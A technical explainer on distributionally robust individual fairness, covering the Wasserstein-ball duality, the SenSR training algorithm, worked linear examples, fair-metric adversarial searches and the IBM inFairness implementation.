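In general, a share $s$ of the population can move a distance of $\sqrt{\varepsilon/s}$, which has no upper limit as $s$ shrinks. Yurochkin and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for Adult. The training set has about 36,000 people, so the adversary could move everybody by 0.03, or move 36 people by 1, which is roughly a standard deviation of age. If the cost were plain distance, a budget of 0.01 would let all 100 people in the table move by only 0.01 each, while one person could still move by 1.

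Yurochkin and colleagues write that the budget forces the auditor to avoid moving people to incomparable parts of the sample space, but it limits only the average squared distance, so the auditor can still move a few people far. Take 100 applicants whom a model classifies correctly, each at a fair distance of 0.3 from the decision boundary, and count errors as the loss. Reversing one decision uses $0.3^2 = 0.09$ of the budget. If the budget is 0.01 per person on average, or 1 in total, the auditor can reverse 11 decisions and a ninth of another, which raises the error rate by 11.1 percentage points. If each person could move by at most 0.1, no decision would change.

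Those 11 reversals are evidence of unfairness only if people 0.3 apart are comparable, and $\varepsilon$ does not determine whether they are. If they are comparable, an audit with the average budget finds a problem that a limit of 0.1 per person would miss. If they differ in something relevant, such as income, the model was right to treat them differently and the reversals are not evidence of unfairness. An auditor who reports a large gap should therefore also report how far the people who account for it moved.

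A small gap does give individuals some protection. Suppose each person makes whichever move of at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ raises their own loss most. Together these moves stay within the Wasserstein ball, so the average increase in loss cannot exceed the gap. No increase is negative, because anyone can stay put. So with a gap of 0.02, at most 2% of people can suffer an increase of 1 or more from such a move, and at most 20% an increase of 0.1 or more. Yurochkin and Sun prove the corresponding result for changes in output. But the bound doesn't limit who is in the 2%, which could include every member of a small minority, so a model could treat all of them unfairly and still pass.

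The argument for averaging over people is that a guarantee for every possible person also covers people who do not exist. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. It also reports that training a network with just 32 hidden units to meet a guarantee over all possible inputs can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several GPUs. Its form of distributional individual fairness sets a fixed limit on the distance between any two people it compares, and uses an average budget only for how far the population may drift from the data, whereas SenSR uses one budget for both. The fixed limit rules out comparisons between people who are far apart, but the final figure is still an average over people.

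DRF can therefore support a statement such as "changes of this size raise the average loss by at most 0.02", but it doesn't guarantee that the model would have treated a particular applicant the same under another name.

### Replacing the budget with a price

The ball contains infinitely many populations, so we cannot check them one by one. Duality replaces the search over populations with a search for one number, $\lambda$, and a separate search per person. Yurochkin and colleagues take this result from *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016). Half of it takes only a few lines to derive.

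Take any population $P$ in the ball and a coupling $\pi$ that reaches it from the data at an average cost of at most $\varepsilon$. Choose any $\lambda \ge 0$. The unspent budget, $\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$, is not negative, so adding $\lambda$ times that amount cannot lower the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \lambda\big(\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\big) \;=\; \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(\theta; x', y') - \lambda c\big].$$

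The coupling sends each person $x_i$ to one or more destinations $x'$. None of these can give a higher value of loss minus $\lambda$ times cost than the best destination for that person, which keeps the label $y_i$ because any other label costs infinity. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_x \big\{ \ell(\theta; x, y_i) - \lambda\, d_x(x, x_i)^2 \big\}.$$

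This holds for every population in the ball and every $\lambda$, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is an upper limit on the worst-case loss. The harder half of the theorem says that the two are equal:

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\varepsilon + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_x \big\{ \ell(\theta; x, y_i) - \lambda\, d_x(x, x_i)^2 \big\} \right\}.$$

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the equality by treating the worst-case loss as a function of the budget. This function is concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more loss than the one before. It is concave because plans can be mixed. For example, the best plan for a budget of 0.01 can be applied to half of each person's weight and the best plan for 0.03 to the other half. This mixture uses 0.02 of budget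 on average and produces the average of the two losses, so the best plan for 0.02 produces at least that much loss.

A concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that touch it from above. The line with slope $\lambda$ meets the vertical axis at the highest value of average loss minus $\lambda$ times average cost, with no limit on the cost. Because people no longer share a budget, the adversary can find the best destination for each of them separately, which gives the sum in the formula.

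The proof works for every positive budget but can fail at zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at a single point, where all the data lie, and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss is then 0 with a budget of zero and 1 with any positive budget.

The adversary gains any increase in loss, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of squared distance. For each of the 100 applicants near the boundary, reversing the decision raises the loss by 1 and adds a penalty of $0.09\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below $1/0.09 \approx 11.1$, the adversary does best by reversing every decision, which would use nine times the budget, and if $\lambda$ is above that value, it does best by reversing none. At exactly $1/0.09$, the gain equals the penalty, and the formula gives $11.1 \times 0.01 = 0.111$, the same increase as the direct count. The best $\lambda$ is also the slope of the curve,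 so raising the budget by 0.001 would add another 1.1 percentage points to the error rate.

The multiplier $\lambda$ also limits how far any one person moves. The worst case includes a move over distance $d$ only if it raises the loss by at least $\lambda d^2$. When the loss lies between 0 and $M$, nobody moves further than $\sqrt{M/\lambda}$, which is 0.3 for these applicants. An average budget therefore implies an individual limit, but that limit depends on the model and the data, and nobody chooses it in advance.

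Yurochkin and colleagues call the function that sends each person to the best destination the unfair map,

$$T_\lambda(x_i) = \arg\max_x \big\{ \ell(\theta; x, y_i) - \lambda\, d_x(x, x_i)^2 \big\}.$$

They illustrate the unfair map with two groups of points, a large one on the left and a small one on the right. Horizontal position is the sensitive feature. Ordinary logistic regression draws a tilted boundary that suits the large group but misclassifies many points in the small one. The unfair map moves points almost horizontally from the small group's side towards the large group, and the loss rises sharply. The map shows where the model fails and by how much, and it can move points to places where there are no data.

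They also state that applying the map to everyone produces the worst population. This is true when each person has a single best destination, but it can fail when there are ties, as with the 100 applicants. At the break-even penalty on movement, staying and moving are equally good for every applicant, and the budget runs out partway through moving the twelfth. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) handles such ties by mixing two maps, one that uses less than the budget and one that exceeds it.

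The difficulty of finding the best destinations depends on the model. When there is only a finite list of possible people, as Xue and colleagues assume, the problem is a linear program whose unknowns are how much weight to move from each person to each other person. For neural networks, gradient methods search for the destinations approximately. For a linear loss, the destinations can be worked out by hand.

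### A linear loss worked in full

Suppose each applicant has a name score $x_1$ and an experience score $x_2$, and the loss is $\theta \cdot x = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. Real losses also depend on the label, but a linear one shows how the metric works without distractions. Let

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

Changing the name score by 1 has a transport cost of 0.01, while the same change in the experience score has a transport cost of 1. Both scores can take any value.

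If the adversary moves a person by $u = x - x_i$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\theta \cdot x_i + \theta \cdot u - \lambda\, u^\top \Sigma\, u.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $\theta = 2\lambda \Sigma u$, so the best move is

$$u = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\theta}{2\lambda},$$

which raises the person's loss by $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \theta / (2\lambda)$. The adversary pays half of that increase for the move, so the maximum is the original loss plus $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \theta / (4\lambda)$. The move is the same for everybody, because a linear loss has the same slope everywhere. Writing $A = \theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \theta$, the dual becomes

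$$\text{ordinary loss} + \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{A}{4\lambda} \right\}.$$

The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is zero when $\varepsilon = A/(4\lambda^2)$, or $\lambda = \tfrac12\sqrt{A/\varepsilon}$. Both terms in the bracket then equal $\tfrac12\sqrt{\varepsilon A}$, so the robustness gap is

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon\, \theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \theta}.$$

For $\theta = (1, 1)$, $A = 100 + 1 = 101$ and the gap is $\sqrt{1.01} \approx 1.005$. The dual variable is $\lambda = \tfrac12\sqrt{10{,}100} \approx 50.25$, and everybody moves by $(100, 1)/100.5 \approx (0.995, 0.010)$. This move uses $0.01 \times 0.990 + 0.0001 = 0.01$, the whole budget, and raises the loss by $0.995 + 0.010 = 1.005$, which matches the gap. Changing the name uses about 99% of the budget.

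| Weights $\theta$ | Robustness gap | Price $\lambda$ | Move $u$ | Gap if $\Sigma = I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.005 | 50.25 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.141 |
| (0.1, 1) | 0.141 | 7.07 | (0.707, 0.071) | 0.1005 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 5 | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |

The last column shows the gap under ordinary distance, which treats the two features alike. With this distance, the gap for a model that uses names as much as experience is only 1.4 times the gap for a model that ignores names. Under the fair metric the ratio is ten, so training against the worst case pushes the weight on the name towards zero much harder than the weight on experience.

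The model in the last row ignores names completely but still has a gap of 0.1, all of which comes from experience, which the model is supposed to use. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ would rule out this model and allow only models that give little weight to experience as well as to names. A sensible $\delta$ has to be large enough to allow the effect that small relevant changes ought to have, but the definition of DRF doesn't specify how large that is.

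In this example, the adversary does best by spreading the budget evenly. Spending it all on one person out of 100 would move that person ten times as far and raise their loss by 10.05, but the average would rise by only 0.1005. If the cost were plain distance instead of squared distance, both plans would raise the average equally. Concentrating the budget works better than spreading it when the loss jumps, as it does at a decision boundary, but not when the loss is a straight line.

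The movement and the gap both grow with the square root of the budget $\varepsilon$, so quadrupling the budget doubles them. *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) reports the same rule for worst-case movement in a wider class of problems, with convex losses, linear decision rules and Mahalanobis costs that can vary from person to person. Small budgets are therefore more harmful than they look, because cutting $\varepsilon$ by a factor of 100 reduces the gap only by a factor of 10.

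Yurochkin and colleagues also use a general upper bound on the multiplier $\lambda$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of fair distance, then $\lambda \le L/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $\theta = (1,1)$, the loss changes by at most $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ per unit, so the bound is 100.5, exactly twice the actual value of $\lambda$.

### When sensitive changes cost nothing

The name in this example is cheap to change but not free. Replace the 0.01 in $\Sigma$ with a smaller number $s$, and the gap becomes

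$$\sqrt{\varepsilon\left(\frac{\theta_1^2}{s} + \theta_2^2\right)}.$$

For $\theta = (1,1)$ the gap grows from 1.005 at $s = 0.01$ to 10 at $s = 0.0001$ and 100 at $s = 0.000001$, as the adversary moves the name score by about 1, 10 and 100. At $s = 0$ the adversary can move the name score any distance without adding to the transport distance. The inner maximum is then infinite for every $\lambda$, and so is the worst-case loss, unless $\theta_1 = 0$, in which case the gap is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,|\theta_2|$. For a linear model on unbounded features, using an exact projector therefore amounts to deleting the sensitive direction and penalising the remaining weights.

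Real features are bounded, which weakens this result. Suppose the name score can only lie between −1 and 1, with half the applicants at each end. For $\theta = (1,1)$, the adversary moves everybody to 1 without using any of its budget, which raises the average loss by 1, and uses the budget to change experience, which adds 0.1. Lowering $\theta_1$ to 0.1 reduces the total increase from 1.1 to 0.2. The increase due to the name is now proportional to the name's weight, so the model can keep some of that weight if the name improves accuracy enough.

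*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models and Individual Fairness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proves that the same split holds for several common regression and classification losses. If the sensitive attribute has an unlimited range, the worst case is finite only if the attribute's total influence on a linear model is zero. If the range is limited, the worst case combines the highest loss among each person's sensitive versions with a penalty on the other weights. The paper notes that sensitive attributes in real data always have a limited range.

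Movement at zero transport cost also violates an assumption of the theorem that SenSR relies on. Blanchet and Murthy assume that $c(x, x') = 0$ only when $x$ and $x'$ are identical. As *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection* explains, this condition guarantees that two populations are at distance 0 only if they are the same. A projector that ignores names violates it, because Emily and Lakisha with the same experience are different points at distance 0. Yurochkin and colleagues recommend such projectors and cite Blanchet and Murthy for the dual, but that theorem does not cover their main example.

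The formula still holds without the condition. The derivation of the upper limit never used it, and Zhang and colleagues' proof of equality requires only that moving a point to itself has zero cost. Kuhn and colleagues' definition of a transport cost requires only this and a mild continuity condition. Ehyaei and colleagues prove a version of the formula for metrics based on causal models.

The bound on the dual variable is less robust, because it assumes that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of fair distance. Two people at distance 0 with the same label must then have equal losses, so the assumption holds only for models whose loss already ignores changes with zero transport cost. Giving sensitive movement a small positive transport cost, like the 0.01 above, avoids both difficulties and makes $\Sigma$ invertible. The choice of this value then matters, as the growth of the gap from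 1 to 100 shows.

### Balls that stand for doubt about the data

Researchers who work on group fairness also use Wasserstein balls, but their radius measures how far the data may differ from the population that matters. Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, train logistic regression with a penalty for treating deserving members of two groups differently, and choose a ball meant to contain the unknown true distribution with high confidence. They assign a positive or infinite distance to changing the sensitive attribute, and interpret it as trust in the recorded value. Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, also use a ball to represent uncertainty about the distribution, but theirs limits each person's movement separately. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From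 Fragile to Certified*, are concerned that measured group fairness can vary widely from one sample of 1,000 people to another. They assign an infinite distance to changing the sensitive attribute or label, so every population in their ball has the same number of women with each label as the data, whereas SenSR's adversary can change a woman into a man at zero distance. Xue and colleagues point out that work on distributional robustness usually shrinks the radius as the sample grows, while they keep $\varepsilon$ fixed. A larger sample reduces uncertainty about the population, but it doesn't change how different two people may be before a model can treat them differently.

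## Gradient methods that train against the worst case

The dual formula involves a minimum over the multiplier λ and, for each person, a maximum over possible changes. Training adds a minimum over the model's parameters θ. Finding the exact worst case after every small update to θ would take far too long, so SenSR adjusts the changes, the multiplier and the parameters in turn, using small random batches of data.

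### SenSR line by line

Yurochkin and colleagues start with some θ and λ and repeat four steps until training settles. The penalty is on squared fair distance throughout.

1. Draw a batch of $B$ examples $(x_b, y_b)$ from the training data.
2. Hold θ and λ fixed. For each example, search for the change that raises the loss most after the penalty for movement:
$$x_b^* = \arg\max_x \big\{ \ell(\theta; x, y_b) - \lambda\, d_x(x, x_b)^2 \big\}.$$
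3. Compare the average squared distance with the budget and update λ, using a step size α:
$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda - \alpha\Big(\varepsilon - \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^B d_x(x_b^*, x_b)^2\Big)\Big\}.$$
4. Take a descent step on θ at the changed points, with the original labels and a step size β:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\beta}{B} \sum_{b=1}^B \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_b^*, y_b).$$

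Step 3 adjusts λ, the penalty on distance. If the batch moves further than the budget allows, the inner bracket is negative and λ rises, so the next batch moves less. If the batch moves less than the budget allows, λ falls. The maximum with 0 keeps λ from turning negative, which would reward the adversary for moving points further.

In the linear example from the previous section, changing the name score by 1 has a transport cost of 0.01, changing the experience score by 1 has a transport cost of 1, θ is (1, 1) and ε is 0.01. The adversary's changes have a transport cost of $101/(4\lambda^2)$ per person, and the right value of λ is 50.25. If λ starts at 40 and α is 1,000, with θ held fixed, the transport cost is 0.0158 in the first batch, so λ rises to 45.8. In the second batch it is 0.0120, and λ rises to 47.8. If λ starts at 60 instead, the transport cost in the first batch is only 0.0070,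 and λ falls to 57.0.

A single batch can raise λ far more than it can lower it, because the transport cost has no upper limit but can't fall below zero. The most a batch can lower λ is αε, which is 10 here. If λ started at 1, the adversary would incur a transport cost of 25.25 per person, λ would jump to about 25,000, and it would take about 2,500 batches to come back down. For most of that time the adversary would hardly move anybody, so the training would be close to ordinary training. Bounded features and short searches make such jumps smaller in practice, but α and the starting value of λ still have to be chosen together.

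Steps 3 and 4 are both gradient steps on the dual. For one batch, the quantity to minimise is

$$\lambda\varepsilon + \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^B \big\{ \ell(\theta; x_b^*, y_b) - \lambda\, d_x(x_b^*, x_b)^2 \big\}.$$

Its derivative with respect to λ is the budget minus the average squared distance, and its derivative with respect to θ is the average gradient of the loss at the changed points. The changed points also depend on λ and θ, but this adds nothing to the derivatives, because a small shift away from a maximum has no first-order effect. This argument only works if step 2 reaches a maximum. If the search stops early, both updates use slightly wrong gradients.

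Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty in advance, so their method has no step 3. SenSR lets the user choose ε and adjusts λ to match. This is convenient if ε has a defensible meaning, but it also makes the inner problem harder, because the user doesn't control how low λ goes.

Yurochkin and colleagues fill every batch in step 1 with equal numbers from each income class, although about three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than 50,000 dollars. Their training therefore guards against the worst case around a population in which half the people are high earners. The budget applies to that population too, so each high earner counts about twice as much in the average as in the original data.

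### Two searches in place of one

Step 2 is one line of the algorithm but takes most of the computing time. In their implementation, Yurochkin and colleagues split it into two searches. The first changes each person's features only within the sensitive subspace, where an exact projector makes all distances zero. They describe this search as a way to initialise the attack. The second changes all the features and matters only when ε is above zero.

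Both searches use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient, so each coordinate moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the gradient's size. A third copy of Adam updates θ, with a learning rate of 0.001 in both experiments. The program resets all changes to zero after each batch, so every search starts from real people's data.

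| Setting | Sentiment of names | Income (Adult) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport budget ε | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Search in the sensitive subspace | 10 steps, learning rate 0.1 | 50 steps, learning rate 10 |
| Search over all features | 10 steps, learning rate 0.01 | 40 steps, learning rate 0.0001 |
| Examples per batch | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Updates of θ | 4,000 | 12,000 |

The learning rate of the full search is ε/10 in both columns. Yurochkin and colleagues always use this value and say that the rate should stay below ε. If it is too large, the model may fail to learn the original task, presumably because the adversary distorts the features the model needs. For the search in the sensitive subspace, a learning rate that is too small may leave the model unfair, while a large one does not seem to hurt.

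Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough idea of why. In the sentiment task, the first search can move a word by about 1 along a sensitive direction. On Adult, it can move a person by about 500, even though recorded gender is only 0 or 1 and no such person exists. The fair metric assigns this move zero distance, so λ does not change in response. For a model's loss to stay low that far out, its output must be almost constant along the sensitive directions. This is close to the case of unbounded features, in which a linear model must drop the sensitive direction altogether.

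The same arithmetic suggests that ε had less influence on Adult than its role in the algorithm implies. Forty steps of 0.0001 move each feature by about 0.004, which adds at most 0.000016 to the squared distance. The search would have to move more than 60 features that far to reach a budget of 0.001. With fewer features, the batch always stays under budget, λ gradually falls to zero, and the number of steps limits movement instead. This estimate is rough because Adam's steps can differ somewhat from the learning rate.

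Yurochkin and colleagues write that malfunctions are immediately noticeable during training and easy to correct, so they needed no automatic tuning. That is plausible when the full search is too strong, because accuracy drops and everybody monitors accuracy. A sensitive search that is too weak is easier to miss, because accuracy stays high and the search finds little unfairness when it barely moves the data points. The developer therefore needs a separate test, such as swapping names by hand. In later experiments, Yurochkin and Sun tuned the settings with a grid search on a separate split of the data.

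### Why the sensitive directions need their own search

The linear example also shows what goes wrong with a single search. At λ = 50.25, the best move changes the name score by 0.995 and the experience score by 0.00995. As the adversary approaches this point, the slope of the penalised loss falls by 1.005 per unit of name score and by 100.5 per unit of experience. These rates are the problem's curvatures, and each is 2λ times the corresponding entry of Σ.

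Plain gradient ascent with step size η multiplies the remaining error in each coordinate by

$$1 - \eta \times \text{curvature}$$

at every iteration. With η = 0.01, the factor for experience is −0.005, so that coordinate is almost exactly right after one iteration. The factor for the name is 0.98995, and it takes 228 iterations to bring the name score within 10% of its best value. After ten iterations the search has covered less than a tenth of the distance and raised the loss by 0.106, when the true worst case raises it by 1.005.

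Even the best single step size, 0.0197, needs more than a hundred iterations. Above about 0.02, the experience score overshoots by more at each iteration and the search diverges. The search is slow because the two curvatures differ by a factor of 100, which is how much more heavily the metric penalises a change of experience than a change of name. Making the metric fairer by reducing the penalty on name changes increases this ratio and slows the search further.

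Searching along the name first removes this conflict. Then only the curvature of 1.005 matters, so a step size of 1 is safe, and a single iteration brings the name score within 1% of its best value. The second search can start from there with the small steps needed along experience.

With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam moves the name score by about 0.01 per step, so it would still need around 90 steps to cover nine tenths of the distance. It also rescales each feature separately, which helps only if the sensitive direction coincides with a single feature. But one of the three sensitive directions in Adult mixes all the features that help predict gender, and the directions that separate names in a word embedding run across all 300 coordinates. A search inside the sensitive subspace can follow these directions with a separate learning rate.

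With an exact projector, the penalty adds no curvature along sensitive directions. If the loss is linear, there is then no maximum in those directions, so only the step size and the number of steps determine how far the search goes.

### Stepping out of a ball and returning to it

A penalty discourages long moves but still allows them. Projected gradient ascent, a standard adversarial attack, instead fixes a radius $r$ and keeps each person within that distance of their starting point. Each iteration takes a gradient step to increase the loss and, if the new point lies outside the ball of radius $r$, projects it back. The radius is measured in fair distance, whereas SenSR uses squared fair distance, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to 0.01 in SenSR's units.

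The simplest way back is to shorten the move. Let $u$ be the total change to a person so far. Multiplying $u$ by a number $t$ between 0 and 1 multiplies its length in the fair metric by the same number:

$$\sqrt{(tu)^\top \Sigma\, (tu)} = t \sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}.$$

If the fair length of $u$ is $d > r$, then setting $t = r/d$ moves the person exactly to the edge of the ball. No other point in the ball is closer, in fair distance, to where the full move would end. By the triangle inequality, any point within $r$ of the person's original position is at least $d - r$ from that endpoint, and the shortened move ends exactly $d - r$ from it.

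However, a gradient in the original features belongs with ordinary distance, and the nearest point in ordinary distance is a different one. A ball in the fair metric looks like an ellipsoid in the original features, long in the cheap directions and short in the expensive ones. To find its nearest point $v$, one minimises $\|v - u\|^2$ subject to $v^\top \Sigma v = r^2$, which gives

$$v = (I + \mu\Sigma)^{-1} u.$$

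The unknown μ has to make $v$ land on the edge. If Σ is diagonal with entries $s_j$, this means solving

$$\sum_j \frac{s_j\, u_j^2}{(1 + \mu s_j)^2} = r^2.$$

For a sphere, all the $s_j$ are equal and the equation can be solved directly. For an ellipsoid in many dimensions, the equation has no general closed-form solution, but its left-hand side falls steadily as μ grows, so bisection finds μ. The program has to do this for every person at every iteration. If Σ is not diagonal, it also has to rotate the data to the axes of the ellipsoid, but it calculates that rotation only once.

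As an illustration, take the linear example with $r = 0.1$ and suppose that a step has carried someone by 2 in name and 0.5 in experience. Shortening the move gives (0.371, 0.093). The nearest point in ordinary distance is (0.999, 0.005), which keeps far more of the cheap change of name and gives up nearly all of the expensive change of experience. The choice affects where the search ends up after many iterations:

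| Step | Return | Where the search settles | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Shorten the move | (0.0995, 0.0995) | 0.199 |
| Ordinary gradient | Nearest point in ordinary distance | (0.995, 0.00995) | 1.005 |
| Gradient multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Shorten the move | (0.995, 0.00995) | 1.005 |

The first combination finds only a fifth of the worst case, although it looks like a natural choice. Each iteration adds a bit of the gradient, which points equally towards name and experience, and shortening the move never changes its direction, so the final move points along the gradient. The method in the last row corrects this with little extra computation by multiplying the gradient by $\Sigma^{-1}$. This is equivalent to working in coordinates where the ellipsoid becomes a sphere, and in those coordinates shortening a move that falls outside the sphere gives the nearest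 point in it.

When the metric ignores changes in name, the method in the last row can't be used, because a projector has no inverse. Instead, we can split the move into a part inside the sensitive subspace and a part perpendicular to it, then keep the first part and shorten the second. The ball limits only the perpendicular part, so the result is also the exact nearest point in ordinary distance. Shortening the whole move would needlessly undo changes inside the sensitive subspace. For example, if a move changes name by 5 and experience by 0.2, a radius of 0.1 requires halving only the change in experience.

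Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, built two attacks of this kind. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over many draws from it. Doherty and colleagues wanted to know how far such a prediction can change between two people within a given fair distance, so they adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which looks only at whether the loss rises or falls with each feature and moves every feature by a fixed amount in the direction that raises it. In their version, Fair-FGSM, the amounts differ by feature. For a Mahalanobis distance, feature $i$ moves by

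$$\eta_i = r \sqrt{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}},$$

which is half the width of the ellipsoid along that feature. The resulting point can lie outside the ellipsoid, in which case a line search brings it back. Fair-PGD takes several gradient steps instead of one.

In the two-feature example, the amounts are 1 for the name and 0.1 for experience. Moving both features by these amounts covers a fair distance of 0.141, and shortening the move to a fair distance of 0.1 gives (0.707, 0.071). This single step raises the loss by 0.778, or 77% of the worst case. Most of this rise comes from the scaling, which lets the name move ten times as far as experience. Repeating the same signed step would not improve the result, because the signs never change for a linear loss.

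The other metric that Doherty and colleagues use is a weighted distance of the form $\big(\sum_i w_i |u_i|^p\big)^{1/p}$, and under it each step moves feature $i$ by $r/\sqrt{w_i}$. They state that such a step cannot leave the ball, but this is incorrect for $p = 2$. Each feature adds $r^2$ to the squared distance, so a step that changes $n$ features ends at a distance of $r\sqrt{n}$, which is ten times the limit if there are 100 features. An attack without a return step would compare people who are much further apart than the definition allows, and would make the model look less fair than it is.

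Both attacks test one person at a time. To assess the model across the whole input space, Doherty and colleagues attack random points from it and report the smallest tolerance that all of them meet. By their formula, they need about 26,500 points to estimate the pass rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. This confidence applies to the share of points where the attack finds no violation, which may be larger than the share where none exists.

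They found that Bayesian networks were mostly fairer than ordinary ones by this measure, and suggest that Bayesian training and averaging may make the gradients smaller. Smaller gradients can mean that the prediction really changes less, but they can also make it harder for a gradient attack to find violations, so part of the advantage might come from violations that the attack missed.

### Cost and software

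Each step of an inner search requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. The number of steps therefore gives a rough estimate of the computation per update of θ. The table covers the two original experiments and two later ones in which Yurochkin and Sun used SenSR for comparison, one on abusive online comments and one on predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

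| SenSR experiment | Sensitive steps | Full steps | Gradient calculations per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10 | 10 | 21 | 4,000 |
| Adult | 50 | 40 | 91 | 12,000 |
| Abusive comments | 10 | 0 | 11 | 100,000 |
| Occupations | 50 | 10 | 61 | 100,000 |

Ordinary training needs one gradient calculation per update, so these runs needed between 11 and 91 times as many. Training time may have increased by less, because data loading and other overheads do not grow with the search, but it probably increased by more than the factor of five to ten that Sinha and colleagues reported for their method.

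The networks were small enough to make this practical. For the two text tasks, Yurochkin and Sun used BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and then trained a network with a single hidden layer on those numbers. The search changes the numbers rather than the words, so it doesn't have to pass through BERT. As a result, the worst-case point may not correspond to any sentence anyone could write. For the abusive comments task, they also set ε to 0 and ran only the sensitive search, so λ had no effect.

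IBM published the original SenSR code, written in TensorFlow. Its later library, inFairness, uses PyTorch and supports auditing, training and post-processing for individual fairness. AIF360, a broader fairness toolkit, includes a wrapper that lets users run the inFairness version of SenSR through an interface like that of scikit-learn, a Python machine learning package.

The library follows the four steps closely but differs from the original program in the search. In IBM's *Source code for inFairness.fairalgo.sensr*, λ starts at 1, the update clips it at zero, and the training loss uses only the changed points. The update compares ε with the average output of the chosen distance function, so matching SenSR's budget requires a function that returns squared fair distance. According to IBM's *inFairness.auditor.sensr_auditor module*, the search takes one step count and one learning rate, with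 no separate settings for the sensitive subspace. The 2019 paper used learning rates of 10 and 0.0001 for different directions on Adult, so a user who copies its settings has to choose a single rate for both.

The documentation also lists noise limits of −0.1 and 0.1. In IBM's code for the corresponding SenSeI search, the search adds random noise from this range to every feature, then takes Adam steps on the penalised objective without any projection. Noise of this size adds 0.0033 on average to the squared distance for each feature that counts fully. A single feature would add more than three times the Adult experiment's budget of 0.001 before the search began, and the search or a higher λ would have to move people back towards their starting points. The SenSR class does not pass on any noise limits of its own, so anyone working with a small budget would have to change the code or rescale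 the features.

### What the search can miss

Gradient ascent climbs towards a local maximum, which may not be the worst case. Suppose a network's loss is 0.3 for an applicant called Emily, rises to 0.5 as the name score moves away from hers, dips, and then climbs to 1.2 near the score for Lakisha. A search with small steps stops at 0.5 and so underestimates the worst-case loss.

The large penalty that Sinha and colleagues use rules this out when the gradient of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement. The loss can then curve upwards by at most $L$ in any direction, while a penalty of λ on squared ordinary distance adds a downward curvature of 2λ. If 2λ is larger than $L$, the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere (it is strongly concave), so it has only one peak.

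For SenSR, the curvature of the penalised loss along a unit vector $v$ is

$$v^\top \nabla_x^2 \ell\; v \;-\; 2\lambda\, v^\top \Sigma\, v.$$

If movement along $v$ has zero transport cost, then $\Sigma v = 0$ and the second term vanishes, leaving only the loss's own curvature in that direction, which λ cannot change. Sinha and colleagues' theory requires a cost that curves upwards in every direction. A cost defined by a projector does not, so the guarantee fails in exactly the directions that matter for fairness.

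A small positive penalty on sensitive changes restores the guarantee of concavity in theory. For logistic regression with weights (1, 1), the loss curves upwards by at most a quarter of the squared score change, and the penalised loss is certain to be concave once λ exceeds $\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta/8$. Under ordinary distance, λ has to be above 0.25. If changing the name score by one unit adds 0.01 to the squared distance, λ has to be above 12.6, and if it adds 0.0001, above 1,250. At such values of λ, the total penalty on name changes must outweigh the curvature of the loss, so the adversary can move a name score by less than 4 units however small that addition is, and name changes can't go almost unpenalised.

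Logistic regression can largely do without the guarantee along a free direction, because its loss only rises or only falls along a straight line, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. With neural networks, it can. Many use ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the gradient jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for deep networks of this type is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They recommend smooth units instead. Yurochkin and Sun's text classifiers used ReLU, so those experiments lacked smoothness as well as a cost on every direction.

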